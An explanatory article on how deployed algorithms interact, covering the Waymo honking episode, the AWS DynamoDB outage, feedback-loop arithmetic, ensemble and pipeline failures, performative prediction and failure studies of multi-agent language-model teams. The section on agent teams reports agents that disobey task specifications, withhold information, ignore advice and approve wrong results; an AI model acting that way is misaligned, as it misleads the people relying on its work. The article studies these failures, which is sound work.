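# How deployed algorithms and people interact: coordination problems and feedback loops

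## What interacting algorithms are, and how a feedback loop grows

Algorithms set prices, rank news, route traffic, score loan applicants and trade shares, and many of them operate in the same places and among the same people. Algorithms interact when the actions of one change what another does, whether they exchange data or only share a road, a market or customers. Engineers mostly test algorithms one at a time. Researchers who study interaction look at what happens when algorithms run together, and why a group of them can fail even though each one passes its own tests.

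In the summer of 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis honked at each other in a San Francisco parking lot, a small example of interacting algorithms. Waymo had given its cars a new rule to honk if another car got too close while reversing toward them. The company told Gizmodo that the rule was meant to avoid low-speed collisions and worked well in the city, though its statement contained no figures. In the lot where the taxis parked, however, both the reversing cars and the honking cars were Waymos. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), a neighbour, Randol White, described two weeks of honking at all hours. Waymo admitted that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often". According to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, residents still heard horns after a first software patch,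 and a Waymo director later announced that the honking had stopped.

Neither car malfunctioned in these encounters. Reversing is a normal way to leave a parking space, and honking is a sensible way to warn a driver. But the reversing car had no driver, and the people who heard the honking were trying to sleep.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows, such as the honking rule. In machine learning, a model is an algorithm that gets its behaviour from data, as a spam filter does from millions of sorted emails. Engineers often combine models. An ensemble runs several models on the same question and combines their outputs into one answer by a vote or an average. A pipeline links models in a chain, so that an upstream model's output is a downstream model's input. A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes the world or the data in a way that affects the system's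 own later input. A coordination failure occurs when each party acts sensibly alone, but the outcome is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by adjusting their actions to one another's.

The honking is a coordination failure only in a loose sense, since cars have no interests and the noise disturbed the neighbours instead. Whether it was a feedback loop is less clear. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions among the parked taxis, but Waymo explained only why a reversing car set off a horn. If the horn did not change how any car drove, the cars interacted without forming a feedback loop.

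### Four channels of interaction

The easiest channel to see is one system's output becoming another's input. Pipelines have such connections by design, but they also appear without anyone planning them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the upkeep of machine learning, describes "undeclared consumers": systems that take a model's predictions as input, perhaps from a log file, without the knowledge of the model's owners. When the owners change the model, they can break these systems. Even an improvement can do this. If a signal has always run 10% too high, a model that uses it has learnt to discount it, and goes on doing so after someone corrects the signal. Sculley and colleagues call the wider condition, in which no part can change without disturbing the rest, entanglement. Engineers under deadline pressure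 can create these connections by using the most convenient signal. A person can also be the connection, as when a clerk reads a score from one program, acts on it and types the result into another.

Unconnected systems may still have learnt from the same data. Their mistakes then tend to coincide because their data has the same gaps. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) raise this worry about finance in *Machine behaviour*, a review that proposed the behaviour of machines as a separate scientific field. They note that trading systems learn from particular historical records and allow for a limited range of scenarios, so it is unclear how they will react to a new one. People supply the data, both by labelling images and texts for a living and through their ordinary clicks, purchases and journeys. If one algorithm has already influenced those clicks, its influence enters the training data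 of every other system that uses them.

Systems can also meet in the people or the resource they act on. Amazon's cloud-computing company gives a detailed case in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, its account of an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. The shared resource was an entry in DNS, the directory that translates a service's name into network addresses. Three copies of a program, the DNS Enactor, independently wrote address plans into the directory, so that the service could survive the loss of one. The failure went as follows:

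- One copy picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and then ran unusually slowly.
- A second copy meanwhile installed a much newer plan and started its clean-up, which deletes plans that are long out of date.
- The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
- The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in force, and the entry for DynamoDB (a database service on which many others depend) lost all its addresses.

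The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand. AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order. The design was flawed, but the flaw lay in the timing between the copies. Based on AWS's account, either copy would probably have left a valid entry if it had run alone.

When the resource that systems share is people, one system can affect another by changing what those people do. A shopper who spends her whole budget on one shop's recommendations has nothing left to spend on another's. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-AI Coevolution* that navigation apps can give each driver sensible directions and still create chaos by sending too many drivers down the same roads.

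The remaining channel is a shared origin. Waymo's taxis behaved alike because one company had given them all the same rule. Rahwan and colleagues compare the spread of algorithms to inheritance in animals, but note that a software update can carry one car's new behaviour to millions of others at once. Algorithms also spread more slowly, through open-source code, shared training datasets, and traders who take a successful strategy to their next employer. People contribute to this spread by copying and buying algorithms. A bank that picks the same credit-scoring vendor as its rivals makes its decisions more like theirs, even if nobody there thinks of it that way. Lawmakers can slow the copying through patents and privacy law. One advantage of uniformity is that a single update can also correct every copy.

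These channels overlap. The taxis shared an origin and a parking lot, and it took both to keep the neighbours awake.

### Direct and hidden feedback loops

Any of the four channels can form a feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues call the loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Predictive policing is a standard example. In a simulation by Ensign and colleagues, which Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a program sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover crime where they are sent, and their reports go into the program's data, so it sends them back to the same districts. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime stops resembling the historical record.

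Statisticians recognise this problem, and the theoretically correct tool for it is a bandit algorithm, which tries options of uncertain value to learn how good they are. Sculley and colleagues warn that such algorithms may not cope with the huge number of options in real products. Adding some randomness to the model's choices helps, and so does preventing the model from influencing part of the data.

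A harder case is the hidden feedback loop, in which systems exchange no data directly and affect each other only through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page on which one program picks the products and another picks the reviews. An improvement to the product program also changes how users click on the reviews. The review program changes its behaviour in response, which changes how users treat the products. Their other example is a pair of stock-market models at two investment companies, which need not know about each other's models. An improvement in one model (or "more scarily", a bug) changes how the other bids and buys.

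Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper does not measure any hidden loops. It is based on the experience of engineers who maintain live systems. Hidden loops are still a concern because a dependency that runs through shoppers' clicks appears nowhere in the code, so engineers cannot trace it with the standard tools they use to trace dependencies between pieces of code.

### The arithmetic of a loop

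Suppose that something disturbs a system once, by an amount of 1. The disturbance travels round the loop and comes back multiplied by some factor *g*, the loop gain. It goes round again and comes back as *g*², then as *g*³. For a gain between 0 and 1, the total effect is

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

At a gain of 0.5 the disturbance ends up at 2 times its original size, and at 0.9 it ends up at 10 times. At a gain of exactly 1, every return is as large as the original and the total grows without limit. Above 1 the returns themselves grow: at 1.1, the fiftieth is about 117 times the original disturbance. (Real loops stop somewhere, because budgets run out or someone switches the system off. The formula assumes that the gain stays constant, which is usually reasonable only for small disturbances.)

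The total effect is very sensitive to the gain when *g* is near 1. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. High-gain loops also take longer to approach their full effect. Reaching 99% of the total takes six trips round the loop at a gain of 0.5 and 43 at 0.9. If the loop closes only when a team retrains its model each month, 43 trips take more than three and a half years. At that gain, a trial that ended after the first retraining would show an effect of 1.9 out of an eventual 10. This fits Sculley and colleagues' observation that loops are harder to detect when teams update their models infrequently.

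Now let the loop run through two systems. A responds to a change in B by a factor *a*, and B responds to a change in A by a factor *b*. A disturbance of 1 in A becomes *b* in B and returns to A as *a* times *b*, so the loop gain is the product:

$$g = a \times b$$

An engineer who tests A with B held fixed can measure *a* as precisely as she likes, but she learns nothing about *b*. Any disturbance she introduces into A stays at its original size because B does not react to it.

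In a hypothetical example, *b* is 0.95 and an upgrade raises *a* from 0.9 to 1.0. In the test, A looks about 11% more responsive, which its owners may well regard as progress. In live use, the loop gain rises from 0.855 to 0.95, and the total effect of a disturbance rises from about 7 times its size to 20 times. The owners of A and B could discover this by comparing their measurements, but in a hidden loop neither knows that the other's measurement exists.

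One feedback loop in the AWS outage passed the threshold. Engineers restored the missing DNS information by 2:25 AM. A second program then had to renew its lease, a time-limited claim, on each of the physical servers it managed. There were so many servers that leases expired before the program could finish, and the failed attempts went to the back of the queue. AWS describes the result as congestive collapse, with no forward progress. At 4:14 AM engineers began to cut the incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues, and every lease was in place by 5:28 AM. AWS does not use the term loop gain, but a queue that refills at least as fast as it empties has a gain of 1 or more. This loop continued for about three hours after engineers fixed its original cause.

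### When interaction stabilises a system

Feedback loops can also dampen a disturbance. If B pushes back against a change in A, the gain is negative and each return partly cancels the one before. At a gain of −0.5, the disturbance shrinks to two-thirds of its original size. Ensign and colleagues repaired the policing simulation in this way, by making the program less likely to send officers to a district as data on discovered crime came in from it. People can steady a system too. In San Francisco, complaints from neighbours led Waymo to change its software. Bots can also help people coordinate, as in laboratory experiments cited by Rahwan and colleagues in which simple bots improved coordination among humans.

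A correction can be too strong. In a loop that runs in rounds, a gain of −1.2 makes each swing larger than the last and opposite in direction. Something similar happened later in the AWS outage. A health-check system normally protects customers by taking faulty equipment out of service. That night it tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed and passed the check. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 AM. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer (a device that spreads traffic over many servers) can remove when health checks fail, which amounts to capping the strength of the correction.

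### Three scales of study

Rahwan and colleagues sort research on machine behaviour into three scales. At the individual scale, researchers study one machine under different conditions, or compare several machines under the same condition. Most work in machine learning and software engineering is at this scale. The collective scale covers machines interacting with other machines, and the hybrid scale covers machines and people together. A road test of one Waymo taxi is an individual study. A study of how the taxis interact during a night in the parking lot would be collective, and including the neighbours and the company's patches would make it hybrid.

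Results from the individual scale do not carry over to the others, because the loop gain depends on both systems. *Human-machine social systems* (2024) states more generally that collective outcomes "cannot be necessarily deduced from individual preferences and behavior alone". The hybrid scale is probably the hardest, since people also adapt, and over long periods each side keeps changing the other, which Pedreschi and colleagues call human-AI coevolution. In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues cited laboratory experiments with people and bots but saw an urgent need to study feedback loops outside the laboratory.

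### Q-learning, language-model agents and Nash equilibrium

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action and situation part of the way toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. When two Q-learners interact, each is part of the other's environment, so the rewards that one is estimating shift as the other learns.

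A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions such as setting prices or sending messages. The program gives the model a goal, a record of events so far and a list of permitted actions. It then carries out whatever action the model writes and adds the result to the record for the next round. Agents from different companies may run on the same model, which gives them a shared origin even if nobody planned it.

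A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome. Suppose two firms earn 2 each if both adopt a new data format, 1 each if both keep the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. Both keeping the old format is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is also a coordination failure, because both would earn 2 if they switched together.

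## Models combined in one system: votes and chains

An ensemble works because its members' errors partly cancel in the vote or average. The errors cancel less when the members often err together.

Suppose that each of *n* models makes errors with variance *s*² (the average squared error, leaving aside any constant bias), and that the errors of any two models have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the summed errors contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and so divides the variance by *n*²:

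$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten models with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.1*s*². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55*s*², which is slightly worse than with two unrelated models. Adding ninety more models reduces it only to 0.505*s*². Extra models shrink only the term (1 − *r*)/*n*, so the variance never falls below *rs*². Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. If each model's estimate of a house's value is 5% too high, the average is also 5% too high.

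If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote is right 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one model. Shared errors also weaken a system in which one model checks another's work. If the first model makes 10 errors, a checker that catches 90% of them would leave 1. But if the checker tends to miss the kinds of errors the first model makes and catches only half of them, 5 remain, even though it would still catch 90% in a test on errors from other sources.

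### Language models that vote and debate

Developers now build ensembles of language models, often several copies of one model, whose members read each other's answers before settling on a final one. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran such ensembles on 7,300 task instances in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round.

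Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Teams built from a single model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but were worse at recovering from mistakes, and Pitre and colleagues suggest that their members shared blind spots. That is what the variance formula would lead one to expect, although the study did not measure *r*. (Separate institutions that rely on similar models can share errors too.)

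Debate can also raise the correlation, since an agent that has read the others' answers is no longer independent of them. In the failed debates, errors of consensus became more common in the second round, just after the agents first saw each other's responses. A debate could succeed despite errors, and 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates contained at least one. But a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

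Outside information helped most. When the agents could retrieve documents, their failure rate on two sets of questions that require several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval probably works better than adding agents because it addresses errors that all the agents share. The study used open-weight models, several of them small, so stronger models might gain more from debate.

### Chains in which every step must be right

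In a pipeline, the other steps cannot outvote a faulty one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, an essay on human oversight of AI, that if each step is right with probability at least *p* whenever all earlier steps were right, then all *n* steps are right with probability at least *pⁿ*. When *p* is 95%, this lower bound is about 51% for 13 steps and 0.6% for 100.

Correlated errors help in a chain, although they make a vote less reliable. Once a task has failed at one step, failing at another makes no difference, so errors that cluster in a few tasks leave more of the others intact. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, shows this effect. Claude Opus 5 passed 63.0% of the individual checks and completed 25.2% of the tasks, compared with the 10.8% it would have completed if its failures had been independent. All 15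 models in the benchmark showed some clustering.

### Entanglement and self-defeating improvements

So far we have treated each step as right or wrong by itself. But improving an upstream model can make the whole system worse, because of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains when this happens. It defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves the upstream model on its own test but worsens at least one downstream model, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new output.

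Suppose a classifier in a car labels objects, and a downstream model reads the ones labelled as road signs. An update raises the number of objects the classifier labels correctly from 90 in 100 to 92. However, the number correct falls from 10 to 8 on the 10 road signs, while it rises from 80 to 84 on the other 90 objects. The classifier's owners see two fewer errors, but the sign reader no longer receives a fifth of the signs. If the classifier now labels the two missing signs as billboards, retraining the sign reader cannot recover them, because they have the same label as real billboards.

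Wu and colleagues' error decomposition covers this and two other routes to failure. Let *L*(*w*) be the average loss of the downstream model *w* after training, and *L*\* the loss of the best possible model for the task. *L*† is the lowest loss that any model could reach using the upstream output, and *L*†_H is the lowest that a model of the engineers' chosen type could reach using it. Then

$$L(w) - L^{*} = \underbrace{(L^{\dagger} - L^{*})}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{(L^{\dagger}_{H} - L^{\dagger})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(L(w) - L^{\dagger}_{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

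Upstream error is loss that no downstream model could avoid, because the upstream model's output lacks the necessary information. The missing road signs are one example. Another is an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which leaves a downstream model unable to identify breeds.

Approximation error arises when the information is present but the chosen type of model cannot use it. In one of the paper's illustrations, an upstream model learns to place points more accurately, but the downstream model can only separate classes with a straight line, and no straight line separates the two classes once the points are placed accurately. Estimation error comes from too little training data. The improved output may require a more complicated rule than the downstream model can learn from its few examples. More data reduces this error but does not restore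 lost information.

Systems with two upstream models can also have what Wu and colleagues call upstream compatibility error, where the best version of one model depends on the other. If the two models err on different cases, a downstream model can use each to correct the other. If an update makes one model agree exactly with the other, the downstream model loses that extra information, even if the updated model is now more accurate. An ensemble can similarly get worse when each of its members improves. The average of ten models, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 with the others, has a variance of 0.19. If an update cuts each model's variance to 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance of the average rises to 0.51.

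### The stereo camera experiment

Wu and colleagues tested these ideas on a system of the kind that a self-driving car might use. A stereo camera judges distance from disparity, the shift of an object between the left and right images, which is large for near objects and small for far ones. The original disparity model had learnt to minimise errors in distance. Its replacement learnt to minimise errors in disparity, and its average disparity error was lower, at 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers then trained two types of detector on the output of each disparity model, using KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes. The scores are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, which rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms:

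| Detection task | Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained only on those within 20 m | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained only on those within 20 m | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

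Car detection probably got worse because of upstream error. The new model is more accurate for near objects but less accurate for far ones, and most cars in the scenes are far away. The drops are only about one point on a single data set, so they would be weak evidence without this explanation.

In pedestrian detection, the Point-RCNN score fell by almost seven points, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detector had also learnt from distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors scored higher with the new disparity model than with the old one.

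This located the fault but only partly fixed it. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 after both changes, slightly below the 34.42 it had scored before any improvements. But perfect disparity values raised the same detector's score for cars to 68.06. A big enough upstream improvement does help, and the danger seems to come mostly from small updates that shift errors from one place to another.

### Updates that break what others rely on

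Downstream owners often do not retrain, because a cloud provider can update a model without their noticing. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed two scores for such updates. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, so a low score means that many of its errors are new.

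If the two lost signs in the road-sign example are the only new errors, trust compatibility is 88 out of 90 (98%) and error compatibility is 6 out of 8 (75%). The 98% looks harmless, but someone still has to check which cases the downstream model needs, because neither score reflects that.

Two versions of a model can be incompatible even when the training data hasn't changed. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 70.5% for both, but the new model got 5.5% of the old one's correct answers wrong, and nearly 22% of its errors were new.

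Their main pipeline example is a text-recognition model that feeds a fraud filter. The filter holds a list of fake company names such as "G00gle", with zeros in place of the letter o. In the simulation, the engineers retrain the text model on five times as much data, but a quarter of the labels for look-alike characters are wrong. Overall character accuracy rises from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit zero falls from 89% to 10%. As a result, the filter misses more fraud. The estimated chance of misreading "Nlke", a fake spelling of Nike, rises from 55% to 86.4%. This estimate treats characters as independent and counts one misread character as a failure.

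People can also be the downstream component. Earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, on which Srivastava and colleagues built, found that users learn when to trust a model, and that a more accurate update can break this trust by failing where the old version was reliable. A doctor who has learnt to double-check only the difficult scans is likely to miss the new model's errors on easy ones.

### Recommenders with two stages

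Large recommenders are pipelines too, because no platform can run its best model on every item for every user. Fast models called nominators each put forward a few candidates, and a slower ranker orders them. Even a perfect ranker can't recommend an item that no nominator put forward. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, Krauth (2022) argues that such pipelines are much harder to analyse as a whole than stage by stage. In his experiments he divided the system's total loss into the ranker's part and the nominators' part, which engineers can use to see where an improvement could help. Missing even one item can hurt performance considerably. In his Amazon data, the top 5 items received 19.22% of the positive responses, about as much as the bottom 50 together. Krauth also experimented with learning which pool of items each nominator should cover, instead of assigning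 the pools at random.

### Fair components, unfair systems

Combining models can undermine fairness in much the same way as accuracy. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that components that are each fair in isolation can form an unfair system. They used individual fairness, a definition that requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose of a task.

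Competition for advertising space can produce this result. An employer bids the same amount to show a job advertisement to every equally qualified person. A shop selling baby clothes reasonably bids more to reach new parents. If the highest bid wins, new parents see fewer job advertisements than equally qualified people without children, even though both bidders treat people fairly by the standards of their own tasks.

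In a chain, small differences accumulate. If each of five screening stages passes 90% of those remaining from one group and 80% of those remaining from another, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second pass all five. An auditor who accepts the ten-point gap at each stage therefore accepts a 26-point gap overall. Wu and colleagues left open the related question of whether making an upstream model fairer can make a downstream model less fair.

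### Teams of language-model agents

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 used small models that passed labels, numbers or coordinates to each other. Developers now also build teams of language-model agents in which one plans, another writes code and a third tests it. These agents pass each other ordinary text, which is more flexible than a label but rarely has a fixed format that a program can check.

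*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It covers 1,642 traces (full records of a run) from seven frameworks and sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. The first is poor system design, which includes agents disobeying the task specification or repeating steps. The second is misalignment between agents, such as when one withholds information or ignores another's input. The third is failed verification, where the agents stop too early or approve a wrong result.

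Human experts developed the categories by closely analysing about 150 traces. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1, a language model, then labelled the full collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. That agreement is good overall, but *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that different language-model judges may disagree about the detailed cause of the same failure.

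The data also contain less teamwork than the number of traces suggests. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalyzed the traces and found that 597 come from a framework whose logs show no change of speaker in 95% of cases, and another 30 come from a system with no messages between agents. Over a third of the collection therefore reveals little about handoffs. MAST also doesn't cover every failure that occurs in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) mapped failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 63% fell into types with no MAST counterpart. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found further types that arise when agents belong to different owners.

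Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove these failures, and the evidence from 2026 so far mostly supports them. Newer models fail less often, but on the CLASHarness tasks, moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 raised the completion rate only from 22.8% to 25.2%. The same kinds of failure also persist. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that investigate faults and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed traces with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the figures were 94% and 50%.

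Adding a stronger model as a consultant can create new failures. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents on software-repair tasks often ignored the advice when the system, rather than the agent, decided when to consult. These studies use different tasks and judges, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with those from 2025. They are evidence that these kinds of failure persist, but not of how fast they are declining.

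### Remedies and what they cost

Training all the models in a pipeline together would deal with entanglement most directly, because the downstream model's errors could then be used to correct the upstream model. Wu and colleagues list several reasons why companies can rarely do this. A cloud provider may own the upstream model, some common types of model cannot pass training signals backwards, and teams retrain on different schedules. An upstream model may also serve thousands of downstream models with different requirements, and someone has to decide which models' errors count most.

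End-to-end tests are more practical. The owner of an upstream model runs the entire system before each update and looks at the final result. For a fair comparison, the owner must also retrain the downstream models, which is a lot of work to repeat for every small change to a widely used component. A final test may also come too late to repair the errors it finds. In Li and colleagues' illustrative model of a 100-step task, a check every 13 steps that repairs 99% of faulty states leaves up to a 3.8% risk that some check fails to repair an error. A single check at the end would leave only about a 1% risk, provided that errors accumulated over 100 steps are as easy to repair as those from 13 and that no step did something irreversible.

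Compatibility constraints avoid some of this burden by penalising the new model for errors on cases that the old one got right. Srivastava and colleagues tested such a penalty on image recognition with some wrong labels. It improved both compatibility and accuracy, but accuracy on the categories with wrong labels stayed below what clean data would have given. The constraint also keeps the new model's behaviour closer to the old one's, which is a poor trade-off if the cases it protects rarely occur.

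Most remedies for teams of agents target handoffs and verification. Cemri and colleagues' own fixes raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another, a useful but partial improvement. *Maat* (2026) places fixed, rule-based checks between agents, such as whether every required field is present and whether names stay consistent across messages. These checks can catch errors that a language model would miss, but only if someone has written a rule for them.

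Training the agents to share information has modestly reduced failures in small models. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), this training lowered the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with verification or termination failures from 58.8% to 53.5%.

Splitting the work between agents can also replace one kind of failure with another. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with teams and found no detectable overall difference in wrongful changes to a database. In one airline test, a team cut these changes from 28 to 14, but 35 more episodes ended in inaction or exhaustion.

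## Several predictive models acting on the same people

Models in a pipeline affect each other through the output they pass along. Models that aren't connected this way can still affect each other if people act on their predictions, because those actions change the outcomes that every model later learns from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Another bank's model then learns from a default that the first bank's model helped cause.

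### Stable and optimal models

The loan example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which named the problem and formalized it mathematically. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome it forecasts.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the deployed model. Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that arises once that model is in use. The model's average loss in use, its performative risk, is

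$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

where *ℓ* is the loss on a single case *z*. The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the cases. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data returns the same model:

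$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all customers have a 70% chance of defaulting and the other half a 30% chance, and that each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% moves the true chance another 0.2 points in the same direction. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for the riskier half, and 74% of them default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually it settles at 75%, where the model is stable because its prediction matches the outcome.

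The optimal model predicts an 83% default risk for the same customers, of whom about 77% default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because exaggerating the risk pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the riskier customers are worse off under this model than under the stable one.

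### When repeated retraining settles

Most teams do not solve for either kind of model. They retrain on whatever data the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature *γ* describes how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one, and so how firmly the data pin the model down. The smoothness constant *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If *G*(*θ*) is the model that results from retraining on the data produced by *θ*, then

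$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which makes this ratio an upper limit on the loop gain. If the ratio is below 1, each round brings the model closer to the stable point. In the borrower example the gain is 0.2, so a few rounds are enough to get close to that point.

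At or above the limit, retraining fails in some cases but not all. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the sensitivity *ε* is low and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with *ε* between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*, where retraining converges to a model with the highest possible performative risk.

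### Several learners at once

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework to *n* companies, each with its own model. Company *i*'s data come from a distribution *D*ᵢ(*θ*₁, …, *θ*ₙ) that depends on every company's model. At a stable equilibrium, each model is the best one for the data that the models jointly produce. At a Nash equilibrium, each company also accounts for how changing its own model would shift the data.

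Companies that keep retraining their models reach the stable equilibrium under fairly mild assumptions. Efficient methods for finding a Nash equilibrium need a stricter condition, roughly that whenever the companies move away from the equilibrium, their combined incentives push them back toward it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extended to several learners another stability result, which covers algorithms that update as data arrive.

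These guarantees cover sufficiently weak effects, but effects that are weak separately can be strong together. One of Narang and colleagues' examples is a set of mapping apps whose forecasts jointly influence travel times. Suppose that each minute an app takes off its forecast for a route attracts enough drivers to add 0.6 minutes to the real journey. If one app's forecast starts 10 minutes too low, the journey comes out 6 minutes too long, the next forecast is 6 minutes too high, and the errors keep shrinking. If two such apps both start 10 minutes too low, the journey comes out 12 minutes too long. Both apps' next forecasts are then 12 minutes too high, the next journey comes out more than 14 minutes too short, and the errors keep growing.

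The gain is −0.6 for each app alone and −1.2 for the pair. The gains add here, rather than multiplying as they did in the earlier two-system loop, because both apps act on the same journey at the same time. A test of either app with the other's forecasts held fixed would suggest that the system settles.

### Predictors that compete for users

A model can also change whose data it receives. In *Competing AI* (2021), Ginart, Zhang and colleagues simulated predictors that compete for users, much as review sites compete for diners. Each predictor starts with a small random sample of the population. Users then arrive one by one and each picks a predictor, and only the chosen predictor trains on that user's data. Users are *e*^*α* times as likely to pick a predictor that is right about them as one that is wrong, where the parameter *α* sets how well informed they are. At *α* = 0 they choose at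 random, and at *α* = 2 they favour a correct predictor by about 7 to 1.

When users were well informed, the predictors specialised. Each of four neural networks that had to recognise five hand postures became good at one or two and poor at the rest. When eight predictors competed on income data, one came to specialise in men and another in women. The specialisation began with chance differences in the starting samples, which made one predictor slightly better for some group. Members of that group then picked it more often, and their data improved it further for people like them.

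Specialisation helps users who find the right predictor, but it makes each predictor less accurate for other users. Ginart and colleagues compared each predictor with a version that received a random user's data after every win, and found that the competing predictors were less accurate on the general population. They also proved that for linear regression with perfectly informed users, there are data sets on which competition among *k* predictors raises the average error to at least about 2*k*/(*k* + 1) times that of a single predictor, which is a third higher with two competitors and almost double with many.

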